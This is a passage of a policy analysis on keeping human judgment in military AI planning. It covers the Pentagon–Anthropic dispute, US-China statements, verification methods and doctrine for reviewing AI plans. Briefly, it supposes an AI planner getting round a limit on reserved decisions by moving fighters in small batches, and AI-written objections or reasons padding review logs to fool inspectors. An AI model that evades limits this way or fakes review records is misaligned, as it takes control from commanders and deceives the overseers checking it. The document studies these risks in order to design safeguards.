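In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the skills assessment and substantial parts of the responsibility bill into its draft of the annual defence act. Liang reports that the draft also bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee's draft does not. The committee wants the Pentagon's test office to make sure autonomous systems work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. CSET treats investment in testing as a costly signal, so a rival could reasonably read a cut of that size as a signal too.

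Some arms-control experts told Responsible Statecraft that the Senate proposals contain workarounds that could make them ineffective. The House committee's version of the defence act is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The final act's contents were still unclear in October, and Frudd (2026) reported in late November that Congress had not passed Kelly's two bills. A statute would be harder to reverse than a directive because a president would need votes in Congress, though those votes might be easy to get if the country were losing a war.

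### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that can't bind itself might let a supplier bind it. If a company sold its model only for certain uses and could withdraw it after a breach, a state that wanted to break its promise would need to find another model first. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested this idea.

In January Hegseth ordered that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon ended its $200 million contract with Anthropic and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. A federal judge blocked the label in late March, but that ruling could not force the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. Kane and Chaudhry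 report that on 1 May the department increased the number of companies that could supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Court filings in June showed that it had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, in Maven during the war with Iran.

Trump's memorandum then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Contracts must ensure that, without government approval, no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system American forces depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* notes that a supplier could not withdraw a model even if it had safety concerns about the military's use of it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit government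 use. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower, since it applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy and lets agencies grant exceptions for up to a year.

The government has a serious argument that a commander can't safely depend on software that a company might switch off during a battle, and that an enemy could try to hack or threaten whoever held the switch. Many people who want humans in command would also rather have elected officials than company executives decide what the armed forces may do. But these arguments don't make the government's own promise more credible, because a rival watching the dispute would have learned that Washington regarded a supplier's limits as a threat to be removed.

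Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the Pentagon some delay and trouble, but did not bind it. A refusal by all eight companies would have caused much more, although the memorandum also lets agencies customise models or build their own. The dispute may have had more influence in Congress. Liang links the Senate's new interest in military AI to unease about the administration's changes, and a Bloomberg Law headline, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), connects the draft law directly to the dispute.

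Even if Anthropic's two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on spying on Americans, had held, they would have barely restricted campaign planning. A headquarters could have let Claude write its whole campaign plan and signed it unread without breaking either one. Central Command used Claude to help choose targets in Iran during the dispute.

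## Could rivals agree to keep humans in command, and check that they do?

On 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. If his account is accurate, the understanding could cover campaign planning, which most national promises barely address.

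### What the two presidents agreed

Neither government has published a text of the agreement, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which sounds as if they had yet to negotiate them. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor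 it.

Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The war that Lacey imagines would meet that condition because people decide to start it, even though AI agents run everything afterwards. Bessent's statement about all military decisions is broader, but a general who signs an AI's plan unread is still involved in the decision. A military could therefore defer fully to AI, at the third step of the scale, without breaking either version. Only the rule against autonomy in major actions would clearly exclude the fourth step, and nobody has said which actions are major. Most decisions in a campaign fall somewhere between moving one squadron, which is presumably minor, and abandoning the Taiwan Strait, which is presumably major.

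China may have accepted the principle in private and seen no reason to publish it. Bessent may also have heard more in Xi's remarks about human control than Xi meant. The presidents' earlier summit, held in Beijing in May, is a reason for caution. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of that meeting and concluded that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. The phrase "human control" could hide a similar difference. Washington might mean that an officer approves the order, while Beijing might mean that the party controls the officer.

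It is also unclear how far the Pentagon considers itself bound. Bessent runs the Treasury, and in the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the Pentagon says that war may come to require completely autonomous systems. A Chinese analyst would probably want that passage changed before giving much weight to a television interview.

### The road to Shenzhen

An earlier agreement was narrower but better documented. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. They did not define their terms or arrange inspections, but each government could at least cite the other's published account.

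Trump and Xi discussed AI at their May 2026 summit. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump. Teams from both sides met around the September trade consultations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House's description, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

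| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents |
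| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomy in major actions (from Bessent's interview) | AI should always remain under human control |

The September accounts match closely except in what they call the technology, but they contain little about what either side must do. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the topics Bessent suggested for future talks included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These dangers threaten both countries from outside, so they are easier to discuss than the two militaries' plans for fighting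 each other.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was talking about advanced AI models in general, which might include their use in military planning. By the end of November neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange due that month had taken place. The presidents may have treated their own conversation as part of it. Their meeting lasted an hour and also dealt with trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so they can't have had much time to discuss definitions. They were due to meet again in Miami in December.

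The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it a pathway to global governance of AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

### Agreements among many states

Larger groups of states have written more detailed commitments. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to addressing campaign planning. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, and should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and guard against automation bias. Nearly 60 states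 had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It isn't legally binding, and nobody inspects military headquarters to check that the states comply.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the support of the United States and China. Both backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. If they are really in an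 assurance game, in which each would honour an agreement as long as the others did, that belief could itself keep them from reaching one.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its review conference in November 2026 produced a two-year mandate for further work. The draft text that government experts have been negotiating defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. An AI planner that sends fifty aircraft to a port wouldn't meet this definition, because a pilot or missile crew engages the target later. A treaty using this definition could therefore ban every autonomous weapon and still allow a military to defer fully to AI on where, when and why to fight.

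### Why want a rival's generals in charge?

A state may want humans to run its enemy's command, even though it usually hopes that command will be slow and confused. In the payoff model, each state that defers to AI imposes a hazard, *h*, on both, so each has a reason to want its rival to rely on human judgment, even if it doesn't care about the rival's welfare.

There is a precedent from the 1960s, when the United States fitted some of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that required a code. American officials discussed the locks publicly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would install its own. They saw an unauthorised Soviet launch as a danger to Americans, and locks could help prevent one without helping the Soviets carry out a deliberate attack. Human review of AI campaign plans is harder to share, because a rival that catches more of its AI's mistakes also fights better.

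People can also stop a war for reasons a planner may not recognise. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy the next day, complaining that the Soviet Union could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber but agreeing to remove his missiles from Cuba. An AI planner might have judged the flight just as calmly, though the language models in Payne's simulated crises never chose to concede. Kennedy also had some idea of how a frightened politician would think, whereas a government facing an unfamiliar AI would have much less basis for predicting its decisions.

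This interest has limits, because a government that knew how to exploit its rival's AI planner might publicly agree to a ban while hoping the rival would break it. Few governments, though, could be confident in peacetime that they knew how to do this.

### The temptation to cheat

Both a lagging and a leading state might have reasons to break an agreement. A promise to rely on human judgment would hurt China more than the United States if China's inexperienced generals were worse than American ones, and cheating would let China catch up. If the United States had the best AI planner, it would give up its advantage by letting people slow the planner down. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he argued that American companies must keep their lead.

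The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly an agreement without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of those involved apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. Secrecy allowed the Soviet Union both to cheat and to go on believing that the other side was doing the same. A change in how military staffs treat an AI's plans would be even easier to hide, because it would require no laboratories or extra employees.

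Inspections don't have to catch every cheat to be useful, however. In the model's original example a state gains nothing by being the only one to defer, so suppose instead that the advantage, *a*, is 6. A state that defers in secret then gets 1. If its rival finds out and also defers, each gets −8. Let *q* be the chance that the rival finds out. Cheating has an expected result of 1 − 9*q*, and complying gives 0, so the state does better to comply if *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. The general threshold is

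(*a* − *e* − *h*) / (*a* + *h*).

If *a* is 12, the chance of detection has to be above 47 per cent. An agreement is therefore easiest to enforce when the states gain little by deferring to AI, which is also when an agreement is least needed.

The calculation assumes that the rival finds out in time to respond. A state that complied in peacetime but stopped reviewing plans on the first day of a war might win before anybody noticed. American violations would also be easier to detect than Chinese ones. American journalists can reveal a change of policy, as they did with the new targeting doctrine, and congressional committees question officials in public, while China has no comparable press or legislature. An American critic could reasonably object that the agreement would constrain the United States more than China, even if its terms were the same for both.

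### What could inspectors see?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest that states could verify military AI agreements through intrusive inspections, limits on physical features that outsiders can see, rules about observable behaviour, and restrictions on computing facilities. Physical limits work for some weapons. For example, inspectors could check a ban on small armed drones without reading any software. But a headquarters where officers question their AI planner may have the same building, computers and number of officers as one where they don't.

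| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss | What an enemy could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Officers challenging and changing an AI's plan | Whether they would do so in a war | How the officers think and where the planner goes wrong |
| Staffing and training | Enough qualified people to review a campaign | Whether commanders listen to them | Where the experienced planners work |
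| Logs | How long reviewers had a plan and what they changed | Plans that nobody logged, and changes made for show | The plans |
| Computing facilities | How much computing a military has | What officers do with the results | The location and capacity of valuable targets |

Researchers have given computing facilities the most attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually work together, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been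 seriously tested.

The paper covers facilities with thousands of advanced chips. An AI planner, once built, might need far fewer, and a military could hide those among its ordinary computers. Even perfect monitoring of the chips would not show whether humans were in command, because a chip does the same work whether a general rejects the resulting plan or signs it unread. Whistleblowers are more promising, because a staff officer knows whether anybody reads the plans. But an American officer could safely report a breach to Congress, while a Chinese officer might go to prison for reporting one, so this method would again detect American breaches more reliably.

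Logs come closer to recording judgment, and rivals can check each other's logs without handing over current plans. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a method in 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.

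When a commander approves a plan, a headquarters using the method could save the AI's draft, the reviewers' comments with timestamps, and the final order in one file. It would send the hash to an international inspectorate and keep the file. A year later, when the plan is out of date, inspectors would request a random sample of files and recalculate their hashes. If these match the ones sent earlier, the headquarters has not rewritten the files.

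The matching hashes would not prove that the files were an honest record. A second AI could write plausible objections to the first one's plan, and an officer could add them to the files without reading the objections or the plan. The headquarters could also leave some plans out. Satellites could do little about the false objections, but they would help detect missing plans, because a brigade that moved without a logged order would suggest that the log was incomplete.

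Inspectors could learn more by testing a staff than by reading its files. Airports already test luggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures and checking whether the screeners notice. In an exercise, inspectors could plant a serious mistake in the AI's plan, such as a fuel depot on the wrong side of a river. If a staff that reviews plans would catch half of such mistakes, it would miss five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, while a staff that signs plans unread would miss all five. The host could still cheat by sending its best officers to the exercise and relying on the AI everywhere else, so the inspectors would have to choose the headquarters themselves, at short notice.

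Any test will sometimes wrongly flag an honest state. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has deferred, and an inspection flags 60 per cent of states that have deferred and 10 per cent of those that haven't. A clean result should lower the government's estimate to 16 per cent, which in the original assurance game would be below the 25 per cent threshold and prevent a race. A flag should raise the estimate to 72 per cent. But over ten yearly inspections, an honest state has about a 65 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Governments would therefore need a way to investigate a flag, and enough patience to wait for the findings before acting.

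### What would inspection give away?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), argue that many agreements fail because the monitoring needed to catch cheating also reveals too much about a state's military. A state will not open its bases to inspectors if what they see would help its enemy attack. Iraq had some reason for this fear in the 1990s, when American intelligence reportedly used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the units that protected Saddam Hussein.

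Inspections to verify human command would expose extremely sensitive information. To judge whether officers had assessed a plan independently, an inspector would want to see the plan, the intelligence behind it, the AI's recommendation and the officers' reasons for accepting or changing it. An enemy who saw all of this could predict the military's next campaign.

Delay removes some of the danger, because a plan for last year's exercise is much less sensitive than a plan for a real war, though it may still reveal a planner's habits. Inspectors from a neutral country could also examine the files and report only whether the state had complied. Nuclear specialists have developed equipment on the same principle, which measures a warhead's radiation and shows the inspector a green or red light without revealing the warhead's design. It works because specialists know in advance what reading a real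 warhead should give. There is no such reading for good judgment, so each side would have to trust the inspectors' own judgment.

### Hotlines, notice and binding limits

States that can't agree on limits, or can't check them, can still adopt confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as notification or a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several for military AI, including an agreement about incidents between autonomous systems. They modelled it on a 1972 agreement that set rules for encounters at sea between American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft.

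The most relevant Cold War example is the Stockholm Document of 1986. Thirty-five states, including both superpowers, agreed to announce land exercises with 13,000 or more troops 42 days in advance and to invite observers to larger ones. A state that suspected an undeclared exercise could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The agreement made it harder to disguise preparations for a surprise attack as training, though it did not reduce the size of any army.

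China and the United States could invite each other to a few planning exercises under similar rules. They could also announce when a new AI planner enters service, say who may overrule it, or tell each other which changes to a campaign always require a senior officer. Each step would provide a little evidence that people were still in charge, and a rival could also learn something from a refusal to take part. According to Xinhua's list of the September outcomes, the two militaries plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum would be an obvious place for these measures, because the armed forces would have to carry them out.

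If an American planner moved bombers by mistake, a quick call over the channel for AI incidents might stop China from treating the movement as the start of an attack. But crisis channels between the two countries have failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A call also helps only if someone at the other end understands the campaign and has the authority to stop part of it. If both sides fought as Lacey expects, their AI agents might carry on with the war even if the officials on the call understood each other.

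A good hotline could make deference more tempting by making an AI's mistakes less dangerous, as the engineers' improvement does in the payoff model. A hotline is still worthwhile, since accidents can happen when people are in command too, but the added temptation to defer suggests that the two governments should combine it with measures that show what their commanders do.

A binding limit could do more, because violating it would give the other side clear grounds to respond. Schelling argued that limits hold best when they are simple and obvious, and Scharre and Lamberth also emphasise clarity. In the Second World War, armies could recognise "no gas" far more easily than "only a little gas". For command, the clearest rule would be that no AI may issue orders to forces without a person's approval. This would prohibit the fourth step on the scale but not the third, and evidence of a breach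 might survive in communications records. A rule that officers must independently assess every plan would prohibit both steps, but two honest governments could disagree about whether a 20-minute review complied with it.

A better compromise may be to protect fewer decisions more carefully. Changes to a campaign's aims, attacks on a new country and the abandonment of a region are rare, so requiring a named officer to approve each one would take little time. The officer would also record at least one alternative and the reason for rejecting it. Negotiators would need to work through invented crises to decide which decisions to protect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

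American and Chinese officers could do some of that preparation together without revealing a real plan. They might imagine a blockade in which an AI proposes that the blockading fleet withdraw and attack elsewhere, then ask who on each side would have to approve. If the Americans named a theatre commander and the Chinese named a party committee, each government would better understand what the other means by a human in command.

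## Can doctrine keep human judgment real under time pressure?

If the United States and China agreed which decisions a person must make, their officers would still need rules for making them during an attack. Doctrine is the set of standing rules by which a force fights. It covers who may approve a strike, what a staff must work out before it issues an order, and how much time it must leave for the units below. A military under pressure from a rival will keep a rule that protects human judgment only if the rule puts it at little disadvantage or prevents mistakes that would do more harm.

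In the invented corps, reviewing every AI plan took about 7 per cent of the cycle, and less if officers did the reviews while the troops moved. That leaves time for some rules that protect human judgment. But American joint doctrine lets commanders depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Commanders who are losing a war will face many such circumstances, so a rule that works in an exercise may not last long in a real campaign.

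### Reserving the big decisions

The simplest rule is that people decide what the campaign is for, whether to escalate it and where to commit the main force, and AI may do the rest.

An American brigade has tried reserving the main planning decisions for people while using AI for other staff work. Three captains from the 101st Airborne Division describe the trial, held during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in an article for the Modern War Institute. Their staff used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, draft the brigade's own orders and generate awkward questions about the plan. People set the commander's intent, worked out the courses of action at a map, chose the decisive operation, accepted risk and signed the orders. In the twelfth hour, the plans officer talked through the finished concept for twenty minutes, and half an hour later the AI had turned the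 transcript into a draft order.

The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The US Army expects a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates, so 23 hours suits an operation that starts about three days after the brigade gets its instructions. The captains say most brigades are slower. By their account, reserving decisions for humans made the brigade no slower than ordinary practice, because AI saved so much time on paperwork. Against a rival whose AI did everything, those decisions might put the brigade most of a day behind on each order. This evidence is three officers' judgment of their own unit in one exercise, at a level of command that doesn't set war aims.

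A series of small moves can get around a list of decisions reserved for humans. Suppose thirty fighters guard the capital and only the commander may send away more than five. An AI planner that sends three a night to the front will have moved half of them after five nights without needing her approval. Doctrine could prevent this by applying the limit to the total moved since she last approved an allocation.

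Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that a human who makes only the final decision comes in far too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human little choice.

In war, commanders would probably keep the list but interpret it more narrowly. They could classify bombing radars in a neighbouring country as self-defence instead of escalation, and treat the main commitment of forces as a series of reinforcements.

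### Plans the commander never sees

*The Triage Trap* (2026), by Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, addresses options that software filters out before anyone reviews them. The triage trap differs from automation bias because the commander can only approve the one option left on the screen. Training officers to be sceptical doesn't help much if they have nothing to compare the plan with.

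Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. He also proposes that the person who finds a target should not authorise the strike, and that analysts should record their own judgment before they see the AI's confidence score. He wants whoever approves a strike to give a one-sentence reason or wait, and he wants questioning a target to take no more clicks than accepting it.

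These rules are for targeting, but an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025 suggests that planners need them too. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a team that asked a language model for a plan early in a wargame about the Pacific. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed half an hour later, and one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly cost the team the game. They call their evidence anecdotal, and a team without AI can also become attached to a bad first idea.

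Separating the roles takes more people, and Talbert accepts that some safeguards would be impractical in a small unit or during a missile attack. He also expects officers under pressure to find workarounds or comply only as a formality. An AI could write the one-sentence reasons, or pad the list with plans nobody would choose. People already pad lists this way, and Henry Kissinger joked that officials liked to offer a president nuclear war, surrender or the present policy.

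### One decision under both rules

In the earlier example of a campaign to retake a port, thirty fighters are over the capital, fifty are at the port and ten are in reserve. On day 12, the AI planner proposes moving twenty fighters from the capital to the port so that the assault can begin on day 14 instead of day 17. The enemy's bombers have stopped flying. The planner estimates an 85 per cent chance that they are under repair, in which case the chance of a raid on the capital would be 2 per cent, and a 15 per cent chance that they are preparing for a raid, in which case it would be 40 per cent. The overall chance of a raid is (0.85 × 2) + (0.15 × 40), or about 8 per cent.

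| Rules in force | What the commander sees | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | One plan and a high confidence score | She can approve or reject it |
| Reserved decisions | The plan, and a separate question about whether to accept an 8 per cent chance of a raid | How many fighters leave the capital, or whether to ask the government first |
| Reserved decisions and competing plans | Both explanations for the quiet bombers, the evidence for each, and two other plans | Any part of the plan, and what to find out before choosing |

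If she sees only the list, she knows she is putting the capital at risk but has little basis for disputing the odds. If she also sees the competing explanations, she can tell that more than three-quarters of the risk comes from the possibility that the bombers are preparing, and that the evidence for repairs is a nine-day-old photograph. She sends an aircraft to take a new one and moves the ten reserve fighters to the port in the meantime. The flight takes three hours and causes no delay because the assault ships are still loading. She leaves the routes, refuelling and timings to the planner.

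Both explanations still come from the same AI, which may have missed a third, that the bombers have moved to another airfield and left decoys at the old one. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a second exercise, about a Chinese cyberattack, in which neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan. Asking that AI for more alternatives might only have produced more plans that left Taiwan out. Wilcox and Metcalf advise people to think a problem through before giving it to the AI. In the port campaign, her staff could spend perhaps ten minutes writing down its own explanation for the quiet bombers before reading the AI's.

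### Authority that shifts with the tempo

A fixed list of decisions reserved for humans applies equally in a quiet week and during a missile attack. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposes that human authority should vary with the tempo of the fighting, the uncertainty and the risk of escalation. People would be in the loop for decisions that commit a state to a course of action, and on the loop when machines need to act quickly. Annett also proposes a third position, "near the loop", in which people influence how the system frames a problem and which thresholds it uses.

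*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds and decision logs that others can audit. Their Breaking Defense article goes further and proposes building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weightings. Slow-changing elements such as the aims would stay firm, while the system's quick reactions would strengthen or weaken with circumstances. They outline this mathematically but report no trial of it, and they don't explain how to turn a sentence like "take the port but keep the alliance together" into a weighting.

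The checkpoints could add very little delay, because people would slow the system down only where the stakes were high. But tempo and escalation risk often rise together. If the enemy's bombers take off as the assault begins, the need for speed favors leaving the response to the AI, even though the danger of a wider war is a reason for a person to decide. Making the checkpoints mandatory suggests that escalation should take priority, but doctrine would also have to cover what happens if nobody answers before the deadline. The safest default would usually be the action that is easiest to reverse.

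Someone or something also has to measure the tempo. If the AI planner does it, its own estimate determines how closely people supervise it. An enemy who understood the system could launch many feints to shift authority to the planner, then exploit patterns in its decisions.

Shifting authority would usually decay because nobody turns off an emergency setting. It might help to let any officer tighten human control at once but allow only a named commander to loosen it, with that permission expiring after, say, six hours.

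### Fewer producers, experienced critics

The War on the Rocks article on headquarters staffs proposes cutting the people who produce information and mostly keeping those with the experience to challenge it. AI would compile briefings and maintain the running estimates, which are the assessments each staff section continually updates. Officers would spend their time questioning the analysis instead of producing it.

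A competing military would accept this proposal most readily, because a smaller headquarters needs less equipment, gives off fewer signals and is easier to hide. But a smaller staff may not cope with losing a section chief during a crisis, and the cuts might leave too few people to have one person find a target and another approve it. Today's critics also learned by producing the estimates that AI would take over, so an army that cut those jobs would need another way to train their successors.

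A ministry that saves time or staff is also tempted to keep cutting. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), Georgetown researchers Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using AI to shorten the 72 hours that American forces take to plan a day's air operations. One risk they list is pressure to reduce the time or people available for complex judgments. They also argue that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless a military adapts its decision roles and human oversight to match.

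The Fort Polk captains want staffs to assume their connections will fail and to rehearse planning without AI. Excluding AI from one planning exercise in ten would be a modest burden in peacetime. In a war, staffs would have little time to practise, and commanders would be tempted to send their best critics to replace casualties elsewhere.

### The person at the approval button

All four proposals assume that a person who can intervene will do so effectively. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times, calls a human who only approves a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure". One reason is that attention fades when a job is mostly waiting.

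The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said there that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system. The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004, when two young men fired a machine gun from a car. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding, but a general reading an AI's summary two hundred miles away would not have seen the panic that led Ellison to hold fire.

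Good training doesn't remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, compares Airbus aircraft, whose software stops pilots from exceeding safe limits, with Boeing aircraft, whose pilots can override the software. Both designs have good safety records, but both have failed. Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, shut off over the Atlantic, and the crew stalled the aircraft amid a flurry of alerts. Any doctrine that shifts authority during a crisis runs a serious risk of handing control back to people at the worst moment.

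The same study has the best evidence that doctrine makes a difference. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with very similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each contact and taught them that parts of the system could fail. In some of Patriot's mistaken attacks in 2003, the system required a person to confirm the target, and the person did. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained staff is in effect fully automatic. But the Navy's approach didn't prevent the crew of the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner, so doctrine can change how people use a machine without making them reliable under extreme stress.

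### Testing whether review is real

A military can find out whether its reviewers have any effect. Kahn argues elsewhere that armed forces are unusually well placed to do this, because they control their users through testing, doctrine and training far more than companies do. Two useful measures are how often reviewers change an AI's plans and how many planted mistakes they catch. Mysyshyn wants tests under realistic time pressure, which would also show how much time a review needs.

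Suppose a staff reviews 100 AI plans at each of three speeds, and the testers have planted a serious mistake in 20 of them. These results are invented.

| Time per plan | Flawed plans caught | Sound plans rejected | Share of all plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 22% |
| 1 hour | 11 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 21% |
| 10 minutes | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10% |

Given ten minutes, the staff still rejects a tenth of both sound and flawed plans, so its review is worthless, even though the rejections might look like active oversight. An hour works nearly as well as four, so doctrine for this staff could guarantee an hour for every reserved decision. If a decision had to happen in ten minutes, commanders would do better to delegate it openly and set strict limits in advance than to pretend that somebody had reviewed it.

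Twenty planted mistakes are too few to measure a staff's catch rate precisely. A staff that catches 14 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent, so a ministry would need to combine results from many exercises. Testers can also plant only the mistakes they think of. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs caught the AI naming the wrong units, inventing control measures and getting travel times wrong by up to an hour. A plan that captures the port but loses the ally who needed it is harder to plant, because officers may disagree about whether it is a mistake.

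Wilcox and Metcalf think technology is changing too fast for step-by-step rules and checklists, and prefer broad principles. Army doctrine has traditionally taken years to write, according to the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026), although doctrine writers now use AI to work faster. With models changing as quickly as Hegseth wants, a rule requiring reviewers to pass a test with each new AI planner would last longer than one based on the faults of last year's software.

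Testing can also deteriorate. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called for reviews after operations and asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Military Times also reports that a Pentagon inspector general's review in May found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, its data platform had lost its funding, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

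### What armed forces have adopted

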